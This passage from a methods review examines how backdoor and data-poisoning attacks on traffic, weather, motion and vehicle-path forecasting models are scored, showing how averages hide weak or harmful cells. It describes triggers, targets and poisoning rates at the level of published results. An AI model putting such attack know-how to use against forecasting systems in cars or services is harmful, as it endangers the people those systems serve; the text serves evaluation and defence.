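| TDBA-Inv | 15.63 | 14.46 | 3.48 | 17.51 | 17.51 | 19.72 |
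| TDBA-GCN | 10.81 | 11.59 | 3.68 | 18.32 | 18.46 | 17.21 |

Separating error inside the target from error outside it matters most on Weather. The target occupies about 17.5% of the forecast positions, so a single average over the whole triggered forecast would be about 12.5 for TDBA-Inv and 13.5 for BACKTIME. These similar averages would hide the gap in target error, which is 3.48 for TDBA-Inv and 23.22 for BACKTIME. They would also hide TDBA-Inv's higher error outside the target, which comes partly from a model that forecasts worse even on clean inputs. A low error inside the target must still be compared with a benign reference before it counts as evidence of a backdoor.

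TDBA's advantage is smaller and less consistent elsewhere. On PEMS03, TDBA-Inv misses its target by more than Manhattan does. On ETTh1, an hourly dataset of readings from electricity transformers, the errors inside the target are 2.22 for TDBA-Inv, 2.90 for TDBA-GCN and 2.74 for BACKTIME. When the target is a steady upward trend on PEMS03, the errors on one architecture are 23.33 for TDBA-Inv and 20.04 for BACKTIME.

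Some of the printed numbers need checking. TDBA-GCN's errors inside the target on PEMS03 are 18.63, 17.06 and 16.94 for the three architectures, which average 17.54 rather than the printed 17.21. Its other two PEMS03 averages, 18.32 and 18.46, reappear in the PEMS08 row. In a test with an up-and-down target, the random trigger has an error of 25.53 outside the target and 15.73 inside. With the upward trend, its errors are 15.96 outside and 24.18 inside, so the two values for the up-and-down target were probably swapped. If they were not, a random trigger would be almost as accurate as TDBA-GCN, which has an error of 15.50 in that test.

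The error outside the target should show whether the trigger disturbs the rest of the forecast. Comparing it with the clean-input error M_c is only a rough check, because M_c also includes the positions inside the target. On PEMS03, the errors outside the target for the random and Manhattan attacks are 13% and 17% below their clean-input errors. A trigger is unlikely to improve the rest of the forecast that much, so the two averages may cover different test windows or positions. A better check is to compute the clean-input error over exactly the same positions and subtract it from the error outside the target.

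M_p^c also combines the steps without the target on the attacked sensors with all steps on the unattacked sensors. With 358 sensors, 107 of them attacked, the five steps without the target on the attacked sensors make up only 15% of these positions. If the trigger raised the error on those steps by 20 vehicles, M_p^c would rise by only 3. Reporting the attacked and unattacked sensors separately would show the full increase.

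TDBA's main claim is that its trigger can make the target appear after a chosen delay, so its results should be broken down by delay. If the target's six possible starting steps are equally likely, one target in six covers the first step, one in six covers the last, and all of them cover steps 6 and 7. Steps 6 and 7 account for 29% of the values in M_p^a, and the first and last steps together account for 5%. The attack could therefore be much weaker at long delays without changing the average much. This is a realistic concern because Liu and colleagues give late targets less weight when they optimise the trigger.

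One TDBA experiment supports the claim that the trigger controls the delay. Removing the information about the target's position from the trigger generator raised the error inside the target from 18.25 to 35.34 for TDBA-Inv and from 16.94 to 30.64 for TDBA-GCN, on PEMS03 with one architecture. If the trigger doesn't indicate the intended delay, the model would tend to predict a blurred mixture of the possible positions. Reporting the error separately for each of the six delays would show how well the full attack avoids this.

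### Forecasts of up to 720 steps

In the 2026 revision of *BadTime*, Xiang and colleagues test much longer forecasts. Their main tests use 96 steps, seven datasets and six architectures. *BadTime* has the lowest target error in all 42 combinations, with an average of 0.288 against 0.673 for BACKTIME. Further tests extend the forecast to 192, 336 and 720 steps, but only for the TimesNet architecture on the ETTh1 dataset.

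The target is a hump that always fills the first 55% of the forecast, rounded down to a whole step. The errors in this table are averages over the whole forecast, probably measured in standard deviations of each series.

| Forecast length | Steps with the target | Clean-input error, benign | Clean-input error, BadTime | Target error, benign | Target error, BACKTIME | Target error, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
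| 96 | 52 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 105 | 0.464 | 0.459 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 184 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 396 | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At every length, the clean-input error stays within about 3% of the benign model's. *BadTime*'s target error is 57% below the benign model's at 96 steps and 45% to 48% below it at the longer lengths, while BACKTIME's target error is 4% to 14% below the benign model's. The benign model received clean inputs, so these reductions include any effect the trigger would have had on a model without a backdoor.

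The value in the last row is an average over 720 steps, so it doesn't give the error at step 720. The target ends at step 396, and the reference for the other 324 steps is the true future, although Xiang and colleagues say they extend the "attackable horizon" from 12 steps to 720. The rows also come from models with different forecasting tasks and target lengths, so they show that the attack still works when the whole task becomes longer, but not how one model's target error changes from early steps to late ones.

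The true-future portion can also make the attack look weaker than it is. As a rough estimate, suppose the steps after the target have the same error as the model's average clean forecast. At 96 steps, *BadTime*'s error on the target steps alone would then be about 0.25, against 1.08 for the benign model, a reduction of 77% rather than 57%. At 720 steps it would be about 0.50 against 1.34, a reduction of 63% rather than 47%. The error on the target would also double from the shortest to the longest forecast, while the published average rises by half. The real values depend on how hard the one attacked variable is to predict, and Xiang and colleagues could calculate them from their saved forecasts.

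The main tests use one random seed. Across three seeds, *BadTime*'s target error at 96 steps averages 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The increase between 96 and 192 steps is much larger than that variation, but the increase from 0.467 to 0.505 between 336 and 720 steps could easily be due to chance.

*BadTime*'s attacker also controls the training, while BACKTIME relies on poisoned data alone and was designed for forecasts of 12 steps. Xiang and colleagues' training objective gives the backdoor its own weight. When they replaced it with a standard objective, the target error at 96 steps rose from 0.312 to 0.561. A little over half of the attack's reduction in target error relative to the benign model therefore depends on that objective, which someone who only supplies data could not set. The comparison with BACKTIME does not show that long forecasts are equally vulnerable to poisoned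 data alone.

### Testing all horizons together

The usual test for comparing two forecasting models is the Diebold-Mariano test. For each test window, the evaluator subtracts one model's error from the other's, then tests whether the average difference is zero. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that the test works with many measures of error and allows for correlation between successive forecasts. Running it separately at each horizon creates a multiple-testing problem. If an evaluator runs 25 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 72%. Correlation between errors at neighbouring frames lowers this chance but does not remove the problem.

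Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposes two joint tests. Average superiority allows a model to be worse at some horizons if it makes up for this at others. Uniform superiority requires it to be better at every horizon. For a backdoor, let $d_{t,h}$ be the benign model's target error minus the victim's in test window $t$ at horizon $h$, so that positive values favour the attack. With $\bar d_h$ for the average over windows and $s_h$ for its standard error, the statistic for uniform superiority is

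$$t_{\min}=\min_h\frac{\bar d_h}{s_h}.$$

If the standardised differences at four horizons are 9.1, 6.4, 3.2 and 1.2, the average test will probably detect a strong effect. The uniform statistic is the smallest of these, 1.2, which is too low to show that the trigger works at the last horizon.

An average of raw errors also gives most weight to the horizons with the largest errors. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) applies a Diebold–Mariano test to the average difference over eight horizons, after removing every year in which any of the eight was missing. For the LTD models in *BadHMP*, the same kind of average would combine differences of 34.0, 116.3, 157.5 and 161.4 mm into a mean of 117.3 mm. If the trigger had no effect at 80 milliseconds, the mean would fall by only 7%, to 108.8 mm. Dividing each difference by the benign model's error at that horizon would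 give the early frames a more equal weight in the average.

Anyone who uses the uniform test should avoid its original critical values. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling's working paper, *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, shows that these values lead to "massive size distortions", meaning that the actual false positive rate is far from the stated one. They recommend standard normal quantiles instead, which give a threshold of 1.645 at the 5% level. Their 2026 journal article confirms that the test then has the correct false positive rate under standard conditions.

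A case with two independent horizons shows how the distortion can arise. If neither horizon has a real difference, the smaller of the two statistics exceeds a threshold of 0.76 only 5% of the time. If the attack has a huge effect at one horizon and none at the other, the smaller statistic is almost always the one for the second horizon, and it exceeds 0.76 in 22% of cases. The threshold has to be 1.645 to keep that rate at 5%.

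The documentation of forecastdom, a package that implements both of Quaedvlieg's tests, gives the uniform test's null hypothesis as the benchmark being at least as good at every horizon. But a test based on the minimum needs a broader null, in which the benchmark is at least as good at one or more horizons. Rejecting that null means the victim is closer to the target at every horizon.

A claim of fidelity at every horizon requires the victim model to pass the equivalence test at each one, with a tolerance chosen for that horizon. Because a single failure defeats the claim, no correction for the number of horizons is necessary, although passing every test may take many training runs.

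Looking for harm at any horizon requires a correction, because each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses a test that searches all horizons and all stretches of months for cases where one forecaster beats another, with a critical value that accounts for the whole search. An evaluator could adapt this test to find the hours of the day and forecast steps at which a poisoned model does worse than a benign one.

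All these tests treat the two trained models as fixed, so they don't account for differences between training runs. They also need to use blocks of consecutive test windows rather than single windows, because overlapping windows share most of their readings. For the motion data of Xu and colleagues, the result of even a correct test over all 25 frames would apply only to further recordings of the one actor in the test set.

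## Finding what averages over actions, datasets and architectures conceal

Xu and colleagues publish results by action for one of their four combinations of dataset and network, Human3.6M with LTD. At 1000 milliseconds, poisoning raises the average clean-input error by 2.4%, but the changes for individual actions range from a 3.2% fall to a 7.0% rise. Errors in the table are in millimetres.

| Action | Benign, clean-input error | Victim, clean-input error | Change | Benign, target error | Victim, target error |
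|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking dog | 160.3 | 171.6 | +7.0% | 188.6 | 8.2 |
| Discussion | 121.7 | 129.7 | +6.6% | 170.8 | 6.6 |
| Smoking | 71.6 | 76.2 | +6.4% | 152.7 | 6.7 |
| Purchases | 132.5 | 138.6 | +4.6% | 189.1 | 7.6 |
| Greeting | 137.7 | 142.4 | +3.4% | 166.0 | 6.3 |
| Eating | 71.3 | 73.6 | +3.2% | 153.9 | 6.1 |
| Taking photo | 146.9 | 151.0 | +2.8% | 180.0 | 7.6 |
| Posing | 181.9 | 186.4 | +2.5% | 188.6 | 7.4 |
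| Waiting | 112.9 | 114.8 | +1.7% | 161.4 | 6.5 |
| Phoning | 109.4 | 111.2 | +1.6% | 151.1 | 7.2 |
| Walking | 51.1 | 51.5 | +0.8% | 158.5 | 6.3 |
| Walking together | 63.0 | 62.7 | −0.5% | 160.8 | 6.1 |
| Sitting | 132.0 | 131.1 | −0.7% | 164.1 | 9.1 |
| Sitting down | 163.3 | 160.5 | −1.7% | 170.8 | 9.5 |
| Directions | 119.2 | 115.4 | −3.2% | 170.8 | 5.9 |
| Average | 118.3 | 121.1 | +2.4% | 168.5 | 7.1 |

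The average increase in clean-input error is within the conventional tolerance of 5%, as are the increases for 12 of the actions, but "walking dog", "discussion" and "smoking" exceed that tolerance. The average gives every action the same weight because the test set has 256 sequences of each. If the movements near a robot were half "discussion" and half "purchases", the clean-input error there would rise by 5.5%.

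The target error varies much less across actions. For every action, the victim's target error is at least 94% below the benign model's, so the average describes the attack's effectiveness well. The worst action also differs between the two criteria, since "Sitting down" has the highest target error but its clean-input error falls after poisoning.

For the other three combinations, Xu and colleagues give only averages, citing the page limit. All three average clean-input errors fall slightly at 1000 milliseconds, but errors on particular actions could still have risen. On CMU-Mocap with the HRI network, for example, the average over eight actions falls by 1.8 mm. The error on one action could have risen by 10 mm if the errors on the other seven fell by about 3.5 mm each.

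### Telling harm to one action from noise

The 11.3 mm rise for "walking dog" comes from one benign and one victim model, and it is the largest of 15 changes. The largest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true value. The 15 changes have a mean of 2.8 mm and a standard deviation of 4.0 mm, so "walking dog" is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the spread were only normally distributed noise, the largest of 15 values would on average be 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so this result is not remarkable. The spread could also reflect real differences between actions, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

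More training runs can show whether the backdoor harms forecasts for "walking dog". Suppose the difference for this action varies between pairs of models with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and new pairs again show an average rise of 11.3 mm. Three new pairs would then be enough to show some harm, with a t statistic of 3.9 against a one-sided threshold of 2.9. The test should exclude the original pair, because its result is the reason for choosing this action.

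An evaluator who instead searches all 15 actions for harm needs a stricter threshold for each. Dividing the 5% error rate by 15 raises the requirement to six pairs. Showing that the rise exceeds a 5% tolerance (8.0 mm for this action) takes nine pairs even without that correction, because 11.3 mm is only slightly above the tolerance. All these counts are minimums, since the new average could easily be below 11.3 mm.

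Xu and colleagues may already have some of the evidence, because they trained four more victim models on Human3.6M to test other injection ratios, but they published only the averages. If all five victim models did worse than the benign model on "walking dog", chance in training the victims would be an unlikely explanation. The benign model could still have been unusually good at this action, so the check also needs more benign models.

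### When one architecture decides the average

Lin and colleagues report target errors for each of three architectures on PEMS03. Their benign models again received clean inputs, so comparing these errors with the benign column is approximate.

| Architecture | Benign | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BACKTIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 26.62 | 26.33 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 16.05 | 17.10 | 14.05 |
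| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 20.55 | 22.13 | 17.68 |
| Average | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |

Random triggers lower the average target error by 38%, but they lower it by 61% on FEDformer and not at all on TimesNet. A failed training run is unlikely to explain the TimesNet result, because random triggers also do slightly worse than the benign model on TimesNet with two other target shapes. BACKTIME has the lowest error on all three architectures, but its lead over random triggers is 8.5 vehicles on TimesNet and 1.7 on FEDformer. TimesNet accounts for 63% of the average lead.

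On PEMS04, BACKTIME has a lower target error than random triggers when averaged over three architectures (26.17 vehicles against 30.01), but its error on FEDformer is 55% higher (25.92 against 16.67). The average hides this because BACKTIME does much better on the other two architectures, where the averages imply a mean error of 26.3, against 36.7 for random triggers.

The FEDformer result is surprising because BACKTIME uses that architecture by default as the stand-in model when optimising its triggers. The result may be unreliable, since the clean-input errors in the same row look anomalous. But the full results contradict the paper's appendix, which describes BACKTIME as the best attack on every architecture for this dataset. The main text makes the weaker claim that BACKTIME has the lowest average on every dataset. On PEMS04, it only ties with the Inverse method for the lowest average,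 at 26.17.

Some attacks work only with particular combinations of dataset and architecture. Obioma and colleagues limit their main DEBA-MTS results to FEDformer and report the other architectures in an appendix. The table shows the implanted effect for five of the six architectures. PatchTST and iTransformer are newer forecasting networks than FEDformer.

| Dataset | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | PatchTST | iTransformer |
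|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.795 | 0.440 | 0.130 | 0.579 | 0.860 |
| PEMS04 | 0.600 | 0.344 | −0.012 | −0.022 | 0.784 |
| PEMS08 | 0.779 | 0.422 | −0.027 | 0.049 | 0.853 |
| Weather | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.280 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Electricity | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.851 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The attack on PatchTST works almost perfectly on Weather and Electricity and hardly at all on PEMS04 and PEMS08, but its average over the five datasets is 0.52, which looks like a backdoor of medium strength. Averaging by dataset also hides PatchTST's result on PEMS04, because the average there over these five architectures is 0.34. Only the individual cell (one combination of dataset and architecture) shows that the PatchTST model for PEMS04 has no measurable backdoor.

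An average can also make an attack look weaker than it is on most architectures. BACKTIME's implanted effect on Weather averages 0.757 across six architectures. The trigger does not raise the attack's success rate on Informer, which is 0.375 with the trigger and 0.398 without it, but the effect on the other five architectures averages 0.91.

### Errors in different units

In tests by Obioma and colleagues, BACKTIME's target error is 17.5 on PEMS03 and 1,505 on Electricity. The error is larger on Electricity because the readings in that dataset are much larger, not because the attack is weaker. Its success rate is 0.854 on Electricity and 0.787 on PEMS03.

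The mean of the five datasets' target errors is 320, and Electricity accounts for 94% of it. If the target error doubled on all four other datasets, the mean would rise by only 6%. In their table, Obioma and colleagues average only success rates and percentage changes across datasets. *DPAL* (2026), which tests a method for adapting financial forecasting models, also avoids averaging raw errors, because datasets with larger numbers would have more influence.

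### Ratios, ranks and worst cells

Dividing each error by a reference error on the same dataset removes the units. The ratios below use the benign model's target error on clean inputs as the reference, which is the only reference error Lin and colleagues published. The first five rows give their target errors averaged over three architectures, and the remaining rows summarise those five in different ways.

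| Dataset or summary | Benign | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BACKTIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Mean of raw errors | 44.0 | 22.4 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 16.4 |
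| Geometric mean of ratios | 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Median ratio | 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Average rank among the attacks | – | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Datasets won, with a tie as half | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Worst ratio | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

BACKTIME ranks first by every summary, but second place depends on which summary is used. Random triggers are second by the mean of raw errors and by the geometric mean, while Inverse is second by the other four. Inverse has the lower error on four of the five datasets, but random triggers have a much lower error on Weather, so they are the greater concern for a weather service. Without Weather, the geometric mean also ranks Inverse ahead, at 0.62 against 0.68 for random triggers.

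The geometric mean multiplies the ratios and takes the root. For errors $E_i$ and reference errors $B_i$ on $n$ datasets,

$$G=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{B_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Recent forecasting benchmarks often use it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses it as the main summary and average rank as a second. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) reports 1 − G as a "skill score", alongside an average win rate. It takes both measures from *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks.

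One reason to prefer the geometric mean of error ratios is that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on the reference. Suppose attack A has errors of 10 and 40 on two datasets, and attack B has 20 on both. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary mean is 1.25, so B looks worse. With B as the reference, A's mean ratio is also 1.25, so A looks worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. This property is useful when the reference is a benign model that may have trained badly, because the benign model's error changes every attack's score by the same factor. It doesn't help with fidelity, which is a comparison with the benign model.

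The geometric mean can hide a complete failure. If an attack's ratios are 0.01 on one dataset and 1 on another, G is 0.1, which looks like a 90% reduction in target error although the attack did nothing on the second dataset. *EnergyBench* (2026), which compares forecasts for European power markets, describes the geometric mean as penalising a model that fails on one series. It penalises such a failure more than a median usually would but less than an ordinary mean, which is 0.505 in this example. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task dominates.

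A single error of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of computer monitoring data, uses a shifted geometric mean to avoid this. A common form adds a constant to every value before the calculation and subtracts it afterwards. The implanted effect needs an arithmetic mean because it can be zero or negative.

Evaluators should average errors over the test windows before taking a ratio. Suppose the benign model's target errors in four windows are 100, 100, 100 and 1, and the victim's are 5, 5, 5 and 3. The mean of the four ratios is 0.79, because the last window contributes a ratio of 3. The ratio of the two means is 0.06, which describes the attack better. *EnergyBench* also averages first, so that a calm day on which the baseline was nearly right can't dominate the result.

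Ranks and win counts avoid units too, but they don't reflect the size of each difference. BACKTIME's error is 8% below the next best attack's on ETTm1 and 35% below it on Weather, but each counts as one win. Shchur and colleagues note that the average win rate also changes when new models join the comparison. A paper that includes several weak attacks will therefore give its own attack a higher win rate. *DPAL* combines win counts with a geometric mean, which does reflect the size of the differences. Average rank and average win rate give the same information, because for $M$ methods the average rank is always $1+(M-1)(1-W)$, where $W$ is the average win rate.

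The worst ratio shows whether the attack failed anywhere. It is the least stable of these summaries because it depends on a single result. It also tends to get worse as a study adds cells, so a thorough study would look worse than a small one even if all differences between cells were noise. In that case, the worst of five cells would be about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the worst of 30 about 2.0.

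### When the average error falls but the average change rises

Suppose one model's clean-input error goes from 20 to 17 and another's from 5 to 6. The mean error falls from 12.5 to 11.5, which is a fall of 8%. The individual changes are −15% and +20%, and their mean is +2.5%. Both calculations are correct, but they weight the models differently. With $E_i$ for a model's original error, $E_i'$ for its new error and $r_i$ for its relative change,

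$$\frac{\sum_i E_i'-\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i}=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{E_i}{\sum_j E_j}.$$

The change in the mean gives more weight to models with large errors, while the mean change gives every model the same weight.

Obioma and colleagues warn in a table caption that the change in mean error and the mean percentage change can have opposite signs. Their results contain two examples, both for TimeGuard, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, on poisoned Weather data. For models poisoned with BACKTIME, the defence lowers the mean clean-input error from 17.0 to 16.2, but the mean percentage change is +0.9%. For models poisoned with TDBA, the mean error falls from 19.7 to 17.5, but the mean percentage change is +2.1%.

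| Architecture | Change after TimeGuard, BACKTIME | Change after TimeGuard, TDBA |
|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | +21.0% | +37.9% |
| Autoformer | +10.7% | −3.6% |
| TimesNet | +6.3% | +4.0% |
| Informer | −24.1% | −36.0% |
| PatchTST | +4.7% | +18.9% |
| iTransformer | −13.4% | −8.7% |
| Mean | +0.9% | +2.1% |

Users can't predict their model's error from either average. FEDformer's error is 21% or 38% higher, and Informer's is much lower. Results on Weather vary a lot between seeds, so part of this spread is chance, but papers should still report more than the mean.

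A single architecture can also create an apparent effect. When Obioma and colleagues ran their own defence on unpoisoned Weather data, clean-input error rose by an average of 4.4% across the six architectures. Informer's error rose by 37.3%, while error for the other five fell by an average of 2.2%.

### How much five datasets can show

Shchur and colleagues test whether a comparison would hold with a different choice of tasks. They draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until they have as many as the benchmark contains, and then recalculate the summary. They repeat this process 1,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

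Estimating the uncertainty of a win rate by resampling requires a reasonable number of datasets. In the tests of Lin and colleagues, Inverse has a lower target error than random triggers on four of five datasets, a win rate of 80%. Resampling the five datasets gives an interval from 40% to 100%, so the results don't establish that Inverse usually does better. BACKTIME has a lower target error than random triggers on all five. Resampling five wins can only produce wins, so its interval would be 100% to 100%, which greatly overstates the certainty. If two attacks were equally good, a given one would still win on all five datasets about 3% of the time.

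Three of those five datasets also contain the same kind of traffic readings, so they are not independent evidence about forecasting in general. Shchur and colleagues avoid reusing one dataset at several horizons because correlated tasks add little insight. An evaluator can average within each field before averaging over fields. In the tests of Obioma and colleagues, BACKTIME's implanted effect is 0.64 when each dataset has equal weight and 0.71 when each field (traffic, weather and electricity) does. Neither weighting is correct for every purpose. *EnergyBench* weights every series equally and notes that its standings therefore measure performance across forecasting problems, not performance where the most energy is at stake.

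Averages are comparable only if they cover the same cells. Some of the defences that Obioma and colleagues tested had an acceptable setting in only some cells, and their averages leave out the rest. One of these defences masks outlying readings during training. In the cells where it had an acceptable setting, it made practically no difference to BACKTIME's average success rate, which was 0.896 with the defence and 0.893 without it. Comparing 0.896 with the undefended average over all cells, 0.795, would make the defence seem to help the attacker.

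### Keeping both criteria in the same cell

A backdoor has to meet both criteria in the same model. Suppose an attack raises clean-input error by 9% and lowers target error by 95% on one dataset, but leaves clean-input error unchanged and lowers target error by only 5% on another. The attack damages ordinary forecasts on the first dataset and barely works on the second. Yet the averages, a 4.5% rise in clean-input error and a 50% reduction in target error, suggest an attack of medium strength that stays within a 5% tolerance for clean-input error.

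Similarly, in the tests of Obioma and colleagues, BACKTIME has its largest average implanted effect, 0.826, on Electricity, where it also raises clean-input error by 66%. Quoting that effect next to the much better fidelity on the traffic datasets would wrongly suggest that one model achieved both.

The following procedure keeps such cases visible:

1. Publish a data file with every cell. Each row should identify the dataset, architecture, action or variable, horizon and seed, and give the benign and victim models' errors for both criteria.
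2. Next to each average in the main text, print the lowest and highest values and the number of cells.
3. Name the worst cell for each criterion. For an attack, these are the cells with the largest rise in clean-input error and the highest target error, both relative to the benign model. For a defence, the worst cell for effectiveness is the one where the attack still works best.
4. Retrain the models in the worst cells with new seeds and print the new results beside the old ones. A result that was bad by chance will usually improve.
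5. Count the cells that meet both criteria, using limits chosen before the test.

For LTD on Human3.6M at 1000 milliseconds, clean-input error rises by 2.4% on average over 15 actions. The change ranges from −3.2% to +7.0%, with the largest increase for "walking dog". Target error averages 7.1 mm and ranges from 5.9 mm to 9.5 mm, with the highest error for "sitting down". At a 5% tolerance, 12 of the 15 actions meet both criteria. The limit for target error hardly matters here, since even the worst action's target error is 94% below the benign model's. These results are based on one training run per model.

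The page limit is a good reason to leave the full results out of a conference paper, but not to withhold them. Xu and colleagues measured the errors for each action on two datasets, with two networks and at four times. These errors come to 736 numbers, which fit in a very small file. *This Time is Different* takes a middle course and breaks down its results by forecast length, type of measurement and field.

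### When an average is enough

Averages take less space and are usually less noisy. If the changes for 15 actions varied independently with a standard deviation of 4 mm, their average would vary by only about 1 mm. But the same trained model forecasts every action, so a bad training run can make all the forecasts worse. The differences between Xu and colleagues' victim models at five injection ratios suggest that the average gap between two models varies by about 3.4 mm, so much of the noise is common to all actions. Averaging over more actions doesn't remove this shared noise, so reducing it requires more training runs.

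An average is enough when the differences between cells are small compared with their distance from the relevant limit. The average target error of 7.1 mm meets this condition, because the highest value for any action is 9.5 mm and the benign model's lowest is 151.1 mm. An average is also enough for quickly comparing many versions of an attack during development, provided the evaluator examines the cells before making a claim about the final version. It can't support a claim that an attack preserves forecasts for every action or succeeds on every architecture, because one bad cell disproves either claim, whatever the average.

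## Scoring vehicle-path predictors that give several possible futures

In a typical automated car, perception software detects nearby vehicles and pedestrians, a path predictor forecasts where each will go, and a planner uses the forecasts to choose the car's own path. A backdoor in the path predictor could make the car brake for a predicted movement that doesn't happen, or fail to brake when a vehicle or pedestrian moves into its path.

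In nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, the predictor receives two seconds of movement and forecasts the next six seconds at two positions per second. One path is therefore 12 points on a map, or 24 coordinates, compared with 1,650 for a skeleton forecast. But most path predictors give several candidate paths, each with a probability, and the usual scores use only one of them.

### Average and final displacement error

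Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over the whole path. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step only. With $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$ for the predicted and the true position at step $i$ of $H$, *PAVE* (2025), which introduces a dataset for testing automated vehicles, gives the formulas

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left\|\hat p_i-p_i\right\|,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\left\|\hat p_H-p_H\right\|.$$

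FDE is the error at the longest horizon, and ADE is the average error over all steps up to it. A model can be better on one and worse on the other. Suppose model A's predictions are off by 0, 1, 2 and 5 m at four successive steps, and model B's are off by 4, 4, 3 and 1 m. Model A has the lower ADE (2 m against 3 m), but model B has the lower FDE (1 m against 5 m).

Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) measure target error when they are computed against the attacker's target instead of the true path. FDE is more useful than ADE if the target leaves the true path only near the end.

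### Scores that keep only the closest path

A car at a junction may turn or go straight on. A single forecast that minimises average error can fall between the two, where no car would drive, so predictors offer several paths instead. The standard score compares each of the $K$ paths with the true one and keeps the smallest error:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\ \mathrm{ADE}\big(\hat p^{(k)},p\big).$$

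minFDE does the same for the last step. This avoids penalising a model for plausible paths that the driver happened not to take. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that the probabilities have only an indirect effect on these scores. Definitions also vary. Under the Argoverse benchmark's convention, which *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) follows, the "best" path is the one with the closest endpoint, and minADE is that path's average error even if another path has a lower one.

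An invented example shows what such a score can hide. A car travels at a constant 10 m/s for six seconds. In the attacker's target, it brakes evenly to a stop over the same six seconds and ends 30 m short of its true final position. With positions sampled twice per second, the two futures are 11.3 m apart on average. Two models predict the same three paths but assign them different probabilities.

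| Candidate path | ADE against the true future | ADE against the target | Probability, model A | Probability, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0 m | 11.3 m | 90% | 5% |
| Brakes to a stop | 11.3 m | 0 m | 5% | 90% |
| Turns right after two seconds | 21.2 m | 16.1 m | 5% | 5% |

Both models have a best-of-three error of zero against both the true future and the attacker's target. On a clean input, model B would therefore count as perfectly accurate, although it gives a 90% probability to a stop that will not happen. On a triggered input, model A would count as backdoored, although it gives the target only 5%. A trigger that switched a model's probabilities from column A to column B would make the attacker's target the most probable path without changing any best-of-three score.

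Scoring only the most probable path distinguishes the two models, with target errors of 11.3 m for A and 0 m for B. A probability-weighted average also distinguishes them (11.0 m and 1.4 m) and is more stable when two paths are almost equally probable.

The right score depends on how the planner uses the predicted paths. Bouzidi and colleagues tested one planner that uses only the most probable path of each vehicle and another that prepares separate plans for several paths. For the first planner, an evaluator has to measure the error of the most probable path. The second requires examining the whole set of paths, because even an improbable one can change the plan.

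*Off the Rails* (2026) tests attacks on planners that generate several paths for the car and score them to choose one. The attacks target this choice, so a safe path among the candidates doesn't protect the car if the planner chooses another. Altering the input at test time, without any backdoor, pushed the scoring towards unsafe paths and produced collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7% across four planners.

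### An attack that aims at a stated path

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues tested Autobot, a path predictor, on nuScenes. The attacker controls only training data. One vehicle performs the trigger, and the false forecast is for a different vehicle. The trigger is a vehicle's position, a manoeuvre over time, two vehicles moving in step, or a combination of position and manoeuvre. The target is either braking along the original path or turning right, and both depend on the vehicle's initial speed.

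For a single predicted path, the benign model's clean-input ADE is 3.5 m and its FDE is 7.8 m. Its error against the braking target is about 8.4 m (FDE 21 m), inferred from two comparisons in the paper. The table gives ADE in metres, with FDE in brackets, for poisoned models with the braking target.

| Trigger | Target error, 10% poisoned | Target error, 30% poisoned | Clean-input error, 30% poisoned |
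|---|---|---|---|
| Position of another vehicle | 5.6 to 5.9 (12.9 to 13.7) | 3.4 (6.0) | 3.9 (9.0) |
| Braking manoeuvre | 6.4 (15.0) | 4.1 (8.8) | 5.2 (11.9) |
| Rare pattern of speed changes | – | 2.9 (4.9) | 3.8 (8.7) |
| Two vehicles in step | 2.9 (8.4) | 2.4 (8.2) | – |

Position triggers raise clean-input error, probably because vehicles in ordinary traffic are often in the same place. In the last row, ADE and FDE may really disagree. At 30%, the trigger with two vehicles in step has the lowest target ADE but a higher FDE than the position trigger. That FDE is more than three times the ADE, which is unusual, so it could also be a misprint.

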